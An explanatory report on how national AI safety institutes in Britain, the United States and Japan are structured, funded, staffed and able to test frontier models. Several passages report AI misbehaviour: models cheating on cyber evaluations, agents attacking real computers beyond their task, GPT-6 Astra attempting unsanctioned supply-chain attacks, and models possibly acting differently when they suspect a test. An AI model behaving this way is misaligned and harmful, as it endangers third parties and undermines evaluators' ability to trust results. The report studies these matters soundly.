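# National AI safety institutes: separate units, institutes inside existing agencies, and networks

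## What AI safety institutes do and how their technical capacity can be measured

An AI safety institute is a body that a government sets up or backs to test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Its researchers work mainly on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network without help, or whether it makes a novice noticeably better at planning dangerous laboratory work. Official names vary. Britain's institute has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, and the American one has changed its name twice.

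*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the British government's reasons for creating the institute. Developers were testing their own models to no common standard, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Some tests also require secret national security knowledge that only governments hold. The department wanted the institute to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would not regulate, declare any system safe, or be responsible for a company's decision to release one, so its influence depends mainly on the quality of its evidence. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has since begun developing and testing mitigations, which are measures to reduce the risks its researchers find.

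Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute on 26 October 2023 (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee). Its founding paper came out on 2 November, during the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its institute that month. Japan followed in February 2024. In the spring of 2024, Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and the European Union's AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law, started work. Canada and Korea opened institutes in November 2024, and the International Network of such bodies first met that month in San Francisco. India announced an institute in January 2025, France created its institute, INESIA, at the end of that month, and China's AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025. The network's ten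 members, listed in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), do not include India or China.

### The "first wave"

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was an early attempt to classify these bodies. It put the British, American and Japanese institutes in one group. All three were technical bodies inside government that dealt with the safety of advanced AI, left other AI policy to other departments, and had no regulatory powers. Their work consisted of research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations were part of all three. The paper left the EU's AI Office out of the group because it is a regulator, and did not classify the bodies in Singapore, Canada and France because they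 were too new or too different.

Araujo and colleagues thought that being small, expert and free of heavy procedure had helped the three institutes keep up with a fast-moving field. They also reported that some critics found the focus on safety too narrow because it left out bias and fairness, while others saw it as a threat to innovation. Other criticisms were that existing standards bodies might already be doing part of the institutes' work, and that an institute that depends on companies for voluntary access to their models may be lenient with them.

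The institutes in the group were much more alike in purpose than in ability. Araujo and colleagues themselves reported in October 2024 that only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, while the American institute had detailed plans. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and seemed likely to take its methods from partners abroad. The British institute answered directly to a ministry, whereas the American one belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Japanese one to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA).

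CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank brief from the same autumn, addresses whether an institute's placement matters by dividing new institutions from repurposed ones. New ones might be quicker and more flexible, while repurposed ones might gain from established processes and expertise. Two categories are too few for some of the cases. The brief counts the American and Japanese institutes as new, "albeit slower", although both grew up inside existing agencies. Singapore, which it counts as repurposed, had already red-teamed a frontier model (attacked it deliberately to find weaknesses).

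### How much is new and how much is borrowed

Institutes fall on a finer scale, from those that governments built almost entirely from scratch to older organisations under a new name. An institute's position on the scale depends on the answers to four questions.

| Arrangement | Who employs the staff? | Who holds the budget? | Who can hire? | Who decides what to test? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
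| Standalone unit | The unit, through its ministry | The unit | The unit, through its own recruitment | The unit | Britain |
| Hosted institute | The host agency | The host agency | The institute, under the host's rules | The institute, within the host's remit | United States, Japan, Korea |
| Funded programme | Outside universities and laboratories | A small government office | The outside groups | The office sets themes and researchers propose projects | Canada |
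| Hub-and-spoke model | Partner institutions | The central office | The partners | The central office, which allots tasks | India |
| Network institute | The member organisations | Each member | Each member | The members, by agreement | France, China |

The distinction between a standalone unit and a hosted institute is the easiest to get wrong, because both have their own name and head, and neither has to be a separate legal body. A hosted institute sits inside an agency that reports to the minister and has an older mission, its own pay scales and its own purchasing office. If such an agency signs the staff's employment contracts, the institute is hosted. The British institute is a standalone unit because its staff are on a ministry's payroll with no host agency in between.

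A hosted institute becomes a funded programme when people employed elsewhere run most of the tests. Funded programmes and hub-and-spoke models both rely on outsiders, but they differ in who chooses the work. Grant-holders mostly pursue questions they proposed themselves, and may drop the subject when the grant ends. A hub can assign a task to a standing team because it controls money the team needs. The secretariat of a network institute lacks that control and has to persuade members, which keep their own budgets and leaders.

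Real institutes mix these forms. Britain's AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that the Alignment Project, a £27 million grant scheme with several backers, had chosen 60 research projects. The institute is still a standalone unit, because its own employees do the core of its testing.

### What it takes to test a frontier model

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes how the institute tests models. The team starts with a risk model, an account of who might do harm with an AI system, by what route, and what help they would need. It then uses the risk model to choose a type of test. Automated question sets need few resources and cover many topics. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, often a hidden "flag" to find inside a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists spend days probing one model.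 Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only another resource, such as an internet search. Every score needs a baseline, from humans or earlier models, to show whether it is high.

The British team set up tiers of testing because time is short. An automated check takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting. Tests that need more manual work take another week or two, and full red teaming or an uplift study takes several weeks. Staff write the methods and a draft of the report before they receive the model, to save time later.

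Preparing a test can take far longer than running it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's researchers then had access to a pre-release version of OpenAI's model for four days in November 2026. The median successful run cost $168, so the main constraint on a test like this is the supply of engineers who can build it.

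Computing power matters more than that figure suggests, because a model's score depends on how long its testers let it work. Testers set this limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of a set of narrow cyber tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more. With 2.5 million tokens per task, leading models had an 80% chance of finishing work that takes a skilled person roughly two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance of finishing work that takes 14 hours. An institute that allows too few tokens will therefore report models as weaker than they are, though extra computing power made no difference on a set of healthcare questions.

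Access to models also varies in degree. To assess models fully, the British AI Security Institute asked developers for a version of the model without its trained refusals, the ability to turn safeguards off, a way to train the model further, and regular conversations with the company's own testers. A tester who gets only the public product can learn how well the safeguards hold, but much less about what the model can do without them. According to Araujo and colleagues, journalists reported in 2024 that some companies were not giving the institute the access it wanted, but the institute denied this.

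After running its tests, an institute has to interpret the results. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute said that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a recorded success may not be genuine. Checking means reading transcripts of what the model did, and the US AISI (2024) devoted a section to this in the report on OpenAI's o1 model. Evaluators have little guidance on interpreting results. The guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July 2026 covers choosing, running and debugging automated tests, but leaves interpretation out of scope.

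Testers also need secure premises and systems because they hold companies' trade secrets and, at times, instructions for doing harm. During a routine cyber evaluation at the AI Security Institute in 2026, the AI agents being tested took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute then tightened the security of its testing environment.

### Five indicators of technical capacity

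An institute's technical capacity is its ability to design, run and interpret such tests with its own staff, computing power and access to models. Five measures together give a fair picture of it: technical staff employed, annual funding, computing power, access to models before release, and published tests of frontier models.

Budgets have to be compared per year because the headline sums cover different periods. CFG notes that Canada's C$50 million was for five years and the American institute's $10 million was for one, so Canada had the smaller annual budget. The British figure is more confusing. Both think tanks listed it as £100 million until 2030, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had described £100 million as the initial investment and promised to repeat the 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued.

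Computing power includes both the machines an institute can reserve and the model usage it can pay for. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so having a supercomputer is not enough to run a long test of one. Pre-release access means a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it. A completed test is stronger evidence of this access than a signed agreement, and it also matters how many days the institute had and which version it received.

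Published tests are the only one of the five measures that is an output, and they show only an institute's minimum capacity, because institutes keep some results secret or give them only to the developer. In mid-2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the American institute received the results, but in October Araujo and colleagues still could find no American publication describing the institute's evaluation work. The American institute published two joint reports with the British institute before the end of the year. Publications also become outdated quickly. The AI Security Institute found that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% two years later, so a test that once distinguished strong models from weak ones may soon no longer do so.

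The indicators reinforce one another. Some companies told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was the first. This is a secondhand claim from unnamed companies, but it is plausible, because good staff help an institute gain access, which in turn helps it recruit more good staff. This also makes it hard to tell whether the staff or the access came first.

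Writing guidance, convening experts and diplomacy do not count towards technical capacity, because a government can do them without computing power or access to unreleased models. The Japanese institute, for example, compared Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's risk framework, and the British one housed the secretariat of an international scientific report on AI safety. Such work can be valuable, and for a country with no frontier developer it may be worth more than another set of tests. Membership of the International Network does not indicate whether a country can run the tests in the network's guide.

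Staff numbers need the most careful interpretation. In February 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, reported two dozen researchers alongside partnerships with 22 organisations. Partners' employees may do much of an institute's work, but the institute loses them when the contract ends. By May the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers, not counting policy and administrative staff, whom many institutes include in their totals. The progress report that gave this figure also announced plans for secondments (temporary loans of staff) with Canada's planned institute, and two countries can both count a person on loan. Part-time appointments also inflate the count, particularly at an institute inside an existing agency, where staff can hold a second post. Ten people who each work one day a week for the institute are equivalent to two full-time staff.

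Announced appointments are also an unreliable measure of capacity. CFG's brief cited David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury among the early British recruits as evidence of speed. But the AI Safety Institute had already reported in February 2024 that Krueger was returning to academia and that Chowdhury, announced as a research director the previous October, would collaborate in some other way. The institute's own main measure at the time was its team's combined years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 150 to 168 between November and January. This partly reflects quality, but one veteran can add as much to the total as several younger engineers, and the total can't be compared with another country's headcount. A comparable headcount needs a date, a conversion of part-time posts to full-time equivalents, and the name of the employer, and it should include only people who build, run or interpret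 tests.

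## Britain's new unit in a ministry and the American centre in a standards agency

The British and American governments announced their institutes within days of each other, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Both would test frontier models that companies chose to share, and neither could block a release. The British institute grew out of an existing taskforce inside a ministry. The American one was placed in NIST, a laboratory agency founded in 1901 that maintains the country's measurement standards and writes voluntary technical guidance for companies.

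By late 2026 the British institute had about eight times the American centre's money and was publishing results from tests its staff had run on models before release. The American centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing most of its results. Some of this gap comes from NIST's pay scales and procedures, but more comes from decisions by Congress, the Commerce Department and the White House that NIST could not overrule.

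### From taskforce to institute

Britain's institute opened with staff, money and a chair already in place. In April 2023 the government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, citing the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce as its model. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The institute took on only the safety research and testing, while the taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the ministry's policy staff.

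The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the institute's *About* page. No act of Parliament created it. The ministry employs the institute's staff, signs its contracts and supplies its everyday office systems. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contains a stray link to a shared folder still labelled "FoundationModelTaskforce", on a server named after one of the ministry's predecessors.

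The unit's main freedom is in hiring. In 2024 and 2025 it advertised jobs for researchers and engineers at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. This combined an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance, which in some posts was about as large as the salary. The allowance let the ministry pay specialists more without changing the pay scale for everyone else, though a senior researcher in industry can still earn several times the unit's maximum.

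So the institute had to offer something besides pay. In an early recruiting text, preserved by the research-funding database GrantForward, it named research directors who had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and promised privileged access to leading companies' models and priority access to national computers. A university could not offer that access to models, and a researcher at one developer would mostly study that developer's own. The institute has since told applicants that it has over 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in mid-2024, and that its structure lets it "operate like a startup". Estimates of its total staff, including policy and support workers, run to about 200.

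### British money, computers and access

The taskforce's £100 million was initial funding. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies current British funding of roughly $80 million a year.

The recruiting text promised priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing power, but that was the price of the whole national programme, including machines that had not yet been built. In August 2024 a new Labour government shelved the largest of them, an £800 million supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, and revived the project only in June 2025. In the meantime, the institute had a claim on smaller national machines and could use its yearly budget to buy time on the developers' own systems.

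Access to models has depended on voluntary agreements from the start. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. No British law requires them to do so, and a company could withdraw at any time.

The institute relied on this kind of access for a test it published in September 2026. Earlier that year, several AI systems told only to complete a cybersecurity exercise had attacked real computers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how staff checked OpenAI's next model for the same behaviour before its public release. They used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, including the attacked computers' replies, so that no command could reach a real machine. They also switched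 off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block forbidden activity.

GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Some were supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people later install. The measured rates are hard to apply to ordinary use because a capable model may suspect that the test environment is simulated and act differently than it would in a real network. The test is much stronger as evidence of the institute's access to the model. The institute had the model early and could run it without a major safeguard, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

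### Ministers and the institute's direction

A unit inside a ministry has no legal independence from ministers, and this has affected the British institute. In February 2025 the department renamed it the AI Security Institute and created a team inside it to work on criminal misuse. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* noted that the change followed controversy over whether the government was losing interest in AI safety, since Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI. Ministers could redirect the institute without consulting Parliament. They kept its funding and its testing teams, and the institute went on to publish more than before.

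The institute has also kept its link to the prime minister. *AI Security Institute*, an encyclopedia article from early 2026, lists Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, as its chief technology officer. The interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The British and American bodies have thus both had temporary heads, which has not by itself stopped the British institute from working.

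Official sources disagree about which department the institute now belongs to. An undated entry on GOV.UK, the government's main website, lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. On its own website, where it posted new research on 1 December 2026, the institute still described itself as part of the science ministry. The GOV.UK entry may reflect a recent transfer not yet shown on the institute's site, but this is unconfirmed. In either case, the institute sits directly inside a ministry. A British prime minister can move such a unit between departments without new legislation, which makes it easy to raise or lower its status.

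### What the British institute can now test

Zero Energy, the simulated company network that took five months to build, is the clearest recent example of what the institute can do. Such a network, called a cyber range, lets an attacker do everything a real intruder would without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, "The Last Ones", which imitates a small and weakly defended company. The institute then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend their networks.

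The institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team planted no weaknesses in Zero Energy, whereas the designers of many ranges leave a chain of them for the attacker to find. According to the team's abstract for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network went through threat modelling, in which engineers work out who might attack and by what route, and then a security review of the design. A model can pass a range with planted weaknesses by recognising a puzzle its designers had in mind. To get into Zero Energy, it has to find a weakness the builders left by accident, which is much closer to what a skilled human intruder does.

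Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the same company, never succeeded.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, the simulated company had no security team watching for intruders, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released product, or how the model would perform against an alert defender. They do show a large increase in ability between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

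These conditions matter differently when judging the institute. Testing without safeguards required OpenAI's cooperation, so it counts in the institute's favour. The setup error counts against it, since staff had months to prepare, although they disclosed the mistake. A private security firm helped build the range and the national cyber agency advised on the series, so even a well-funded unit with its own engineers borrows expertise for work of this kind. When a model succeeds every time, the range can no longer measure how much better the next one is. The institute expects to test other developers' models on the range, which would at least show how far each has progressed, but it will soon need a harder test.

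One benefit of the institute's place in central government is that the National Cyber Security Centre takes part in its work. With a former GCHQ official at its head, the institute is also well placed to draw on the secret knowledge that some tests need. The American centre has a narrower remit in this area. NIST's official description of it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, and makes it responsible for coordinating with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on the rest.

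### What NIST gave the American centre

The American government could move quickly in 2023 because NIST already had most of what a new office lacks. It had a payroll, laboratories and statisticians, and in January of that year it had published a widely used framework for managing AI risks. Above all, it had people who had spent their careers on measurement, and few governments could have given an AI institute such colleagues. Any score on an AI test has some error, and many evaluators report the score without saying how they would estimate that error. AI 800-3, a recent NIST guide, argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model when they analyse the results of tests on language models.

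Companies also knew NIST and had little to fear from it, because it does not regulate or fine anyone and its standards work depends on voluntary participation. The centre is officially industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial systems. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. OpenAI's request is evidence of the centre's good standing with industry, but outsiders may wonder how rigorously the centre tests a company that lobbies for its budget.

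NIST's legal powers helped as well. An American federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with a private organisation. Both sides may contribute staff, equipment and premises, but only the partner may contribute money. The law protects trade secrets that the partner hands over, and lets the laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years. For a company considering whether to show the government an unreleased model, these protections are the main attraction of such an agreement. The centre has used one with OpenMined, a non-profit, according to a NIST list of its AI work. The same list includes a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, on evaluating AI models at the purchasing stage. A testing body with no power over releases may still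 have some influence if its results affect what the government buys.

### What came with the host

Because the American centre is part of NIST, it has to follow federal rules on pay and hiring. The law caps most salaries on the government's general pay scale at a little under $200,000 a year, and NIST's own pay bands stop at about the same level. This is a severe limit for an employer competing with Californian AI companies. But the British institute's top advertised salary, £145,000, is worth about $190,000, so pay alone cannot explain why the British institute grew so much larger. The American rules may do more harm by slowing appointments and making managers seek exceptions for unusual candidates.

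Money is the harder limit. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), which also covers a bill to write the centre into law. Estimates of its staff run to about 60. At that size, the centre would have about $167,000 per person, which would barely cover salaries and benefits, let alone long runs on expensive models.

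The centre is small because Congress allocated it little money, not because its host agency is poor. NIST's (2009) organisation chart, last updated in September 2025, includes the research and development office of CHIPS for America, the federal programme to revive semiconductor manufacturing. That office has since signed a $500 million award to a single company, SandboxAQ, so NIST can administer a contract worth fifty times the centre's yearly allocation. A standalone American unit with the same allocation would have been just as short of money, and would also have had to fund its own payroll and premises.

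### Changes of name and director

The centre has changed its name twice, but its mission changed only the first time. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March 2026 list the centre's focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, securing the use of American systems, and protecting them from adversaries. Testing still fits under several of these areas, but the word "safety" has gone, and part of the work is now trade diplomacy. The official description includes guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

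The second renaming, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, followed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Agencies then began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the president's preferred term. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), which NASA updated in November 2026, explains that the agency has been rewording its public material under the order. NIST's description of the centre now refers throughout to "SI systems", but the tasks it lists are recognisably those of an AI testing body.

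Losing directors did more damage. In April 2026 the centre's new director was fired after only days in the post. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. MeriTalk, a government technology news service, counted his departure as the second change of leadership in three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a Commerce Department official described the appointment as interim from the outset. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

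Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has served as the centre's acting director while the post has been vacant. This is a benefit of being inside an agency, because a standalone unit would have had nobody above it to step in. But Raman also has to run NIST, so he has little time to persuade companies to share models or to recruit people who have better-paid offers, work that would normally take up much of a director's week.

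### The halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It told the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, gives these details and does not list the centre among the agencies responsible for the classified process.

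That same month, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the news from the *Wall Street Journal*, which cited anonymous sources, and described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public learns. Budd, a senator from the president's Republican Party, wrote to two White House officials on 30 June asking that the centre resume publishing. He argued that its public reports had helped outside researchers and had exposed security flaws in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

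The centre still publishes some of its work. It posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide to uplift studies, which the centre issued on 24 November and which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The centre has also published practices for dealing with incidents during the training and testing of models. But outsiders can no longer see its testing of new American frontier models, the work that matters most for judging technical capacity.

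This makes the centre's present ability hard to assess. It may be running strong tests and sending the results to other parts of government, or it may have lost the people who could run them. Britain's AI Security Institute is easier to assess in 2026 because it has published reports steadily, up to a July case study in which its engineers used frontier models to look for security faults in their own research platform.

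### Whether the centre still belongs to NIST

Official records show that the centre was still part of NIST at the end of November 2026, though its recent work is harder to establish. When Lutnick reformed it in 2025, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the centre would "continue to operate within NIST". The slides of March 2026 list it among NIST's AI programmes, next to the Information Technology Laboratory. The strongest and latest evidence is the uplift guide of 24 November 2026, which appeared in NIST's series of special publications under the name "NIST CAISSI", after the renaming and the first reports of officials moving to the White House.

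Two pieces of weak evidence suggest otherwise. The organisation chart of September 2025 does not name the centre, but it shows only the top layers of the agency. According to the official description, the centre will work with "NIST organizations" and "NIST staff", which makes it sound like a separate body. But offices inside a large agency often write about their colleagues this way, and the 2025 reform used similar wording while stating plainly that the centre would stay where it was.

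ABC News nevertheless calls the centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department", while also noting that the head of its parent institute is its acting director. The centre has its own name, mission and staff, but it is independent only in a weak sense because its host supplies its director, payroll and publication series. The table compares both institutes with the features of a standalone unit.

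| Feature | British institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Own head | Yes; an interim director in early 2026 | An acting director who also runs NIST |
| Own budget | Yes, from its ministry | Up to $10 million, through NIST |
| Own recruitment | Yes, with allowances above civil service pay | Under NIST's rules |
| Line to ministers | Direct | Through NIST, with informal reporting to the White House |
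| Separate legal body | No | No |

The last row shows why "standalone" can mislead. The British institute could not refuse an order, though the word suggests it could. Its ministry could cut its budget, change its name or stop its reports at any time. The institute does have the administrative freedom to choose its staff, plan its own spending and take a problem to a minister without first persuading the head of a larger agency. These freedoms help a government build an institute quickly, but they don't protect it once ministers lose interest.

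### The White House link

Press accounts differ on the centre's relationship with the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

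Neither account describes a transfer of the centre, since three people can work from another building while NIST keeps paying them and their colleagues. The influence also began before the autumn. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around April, the month it changed directors.

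Critics of the link fear for the centre's independence. They told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on issues from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The June halt lends some support to these fears, because officials who can stop all reports can also hold back one they dislike. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds further support, reporting that Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents on the government's voluntary testing scheme, despite a September agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them.

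The halt also weakens one version of the critics' case, that NIST had kept the centre safe until the White House stepped in. Administration officials blocked the centre's reports while it was still part of NIST, four months before anyone reported a move, and NIST could not prevent this despite its long reputation for neutrality.

Supporters of the link expect it to give the centre more influence. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. Others told the Associated Press that the centre might gain more prominence, and perhaps more funding. The argument is reasonable, because the June order had given the classified work to larger and more powerful agencies, and a small office in a standards laboratory could easily have ended up testing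 models for people who had already made up their minds. Officials who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross can at least show them a test result before a model is released.

British experience gives the supporters' case some backing. Hogarth's taskforce reported to the prime minister, the institute's chief technology officer has advised one, and the institute kept publishing throughout. But Britain also gave its unit money and room to recruit. As of November, the American centre had its new reporting line, but its budget was still $10 million and it had no permanent director. On that evidence the loss is better documented than the gain, though an arrangement a few weeks old has had little time to produce a larger budget. The arrangement may not last in its present form either. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the administration's AI czar to coordinate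 federal work on the technology, so the centre's officials may soon answer to him as well.

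## Japan's institute as a secretariat inside the agency IPA

Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024, eight weeks after Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced it on 21 December 2023, according to the Japanese news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026). The government could move this fast because it put the institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works on computer security and IT skills. IPA answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency.

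Japan's institute sits inside IPA much as the American one sits inside NIST, but its structure has more layers because the government also linked it to a dozen ministries and four other research organisations. For most of its first two and a half years, the institute wrote guides for companies and worked on standards. In October 2026 it published its own tests of recent AI models, so the most pessimistic official accounts of its abilities, written that spring, are partly out of date.

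IPA's English name is unsettled. In slides dated 1 July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) calls its host the "Innovation Platform Agency" in two places and the "IT Promotion Agency, Japan" in a third. *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), an OECD database entry added on 30 July, still uses "Information-technology Promotion Agency". IPA may have been changing its English name that summer while keeping the same initials. News reports that autumn used the same Japanese name as before.

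### Twelve ministries and five organisations

According to the July slides, 12 ministries and agencies and five "related organizations" take part in the institute. The ministries and agencies include those responsible for defence, the police, health, transport and agriculture. The related organizations are IPA itself and four research bodies: the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), the National Institute of Informatics (NII), the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), and RIKEN, a large laboratory for the natural sciences. Most people would use "the institute" to mean its secretariat, a few dozen people who work at IPA.

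| Layer | Who belongs to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The 12 ministries and agencies, led by the Cabinet Office, with the five organisations | Reviews government policy on AI safety and receives reports on the institute's plans and results |
| Steering committee | The institute's director, as chair, with working groups and subcommittees below | Assesses projects |
| Secretariat | The institute's own teams, inside IPA | Does the daily work |
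| Partnership | IPA, NICT, NII, AIST and RIKEN | Carries out joint research and gives the institute advice and information |

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the Japanese government, leads the council and has the most say over the institute's direction, but other ministries supervise IPA. All five organisations, including IPA as the host, have signed partnership agreements with the institute. In the terms used for other countries, Japan has a hosted institute with something close to a network institute attached.

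### How a new evaluation would start

Suppose the institute wanted to test AI agents that book treatment and update patients' records in hospitals. Following the route in the official charts, the Cabinet Office would first take the subject to the council, where the health ministry would have views on patient safety and the Digital Agency on data. Once the ministries agreed that hospital agents were a priority, the secretariat's planning staff would write a project plan, and the steering committee would assess it. A working group on healthcare, whose members come mostly from the private sector, might suggest realistic cases to test.

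The secretariat would then need data, software and people. It might ask NII for test questions in Japanese and NICT for a platform to run them on, and each laboratory would apply its own rules about who may see patient records and on which computers. If the work needed a contractor, the money to pay it would be routed separately. A Cabinet Office project sheet for a programme to develop AI guides and benchmarks shows funds passing from the Cabinet Office to METI, then to IPA as an operating grant, and then to private companies. At the end the institute would report to the council, and the health ministry would decide whether to change its own rules.

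Each step has a purpose, since a ministry that has helped to plan a test is more likely to act on the result, and patient records need protection whoever holds them. But each step also takes time, and the institute notes that AI companies now replace their products every month or quarter. Committee delays do little harm to a guide that companies will use for years, but they could make a test of a particular model worthless if the model is replaced before the test is finished.

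### A part-time director and borrowed staff

Akiko Murakami, the director, worked at IBM Japan for more than 20 years before joining the insurance group Sompo. She has led the institute since it opened, but 春夏冬 notes that the post is part-time, and the July slides list her as the current group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings. An insurer mostly buys AI and does not develop frontier models, so the conflict of interest is milder than it would be for someone at an AI company. Her limited time may matter more, because a full-time director could spend far more of the week recruiting researchers and negotiating access to unreleased models.

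Many of her colleagues have another employer or a second post. Satoshi Sekine, one of three deputy directors, also belongs to NII. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a presentation on responding to AI incidents, lists Nimura as both technology lead at the institute and a member of an IPA engineering department. 瀬光, a member of the technical team, joined in April 2024 on secondment from Mitsubishi Electric after working on surveillance video and air-conditioning data (瀬光, 2025, *マルチターン自動レッドチーミングとAISI国際ネットワーク*). These arrangements bring in people the institute could not easily hire.

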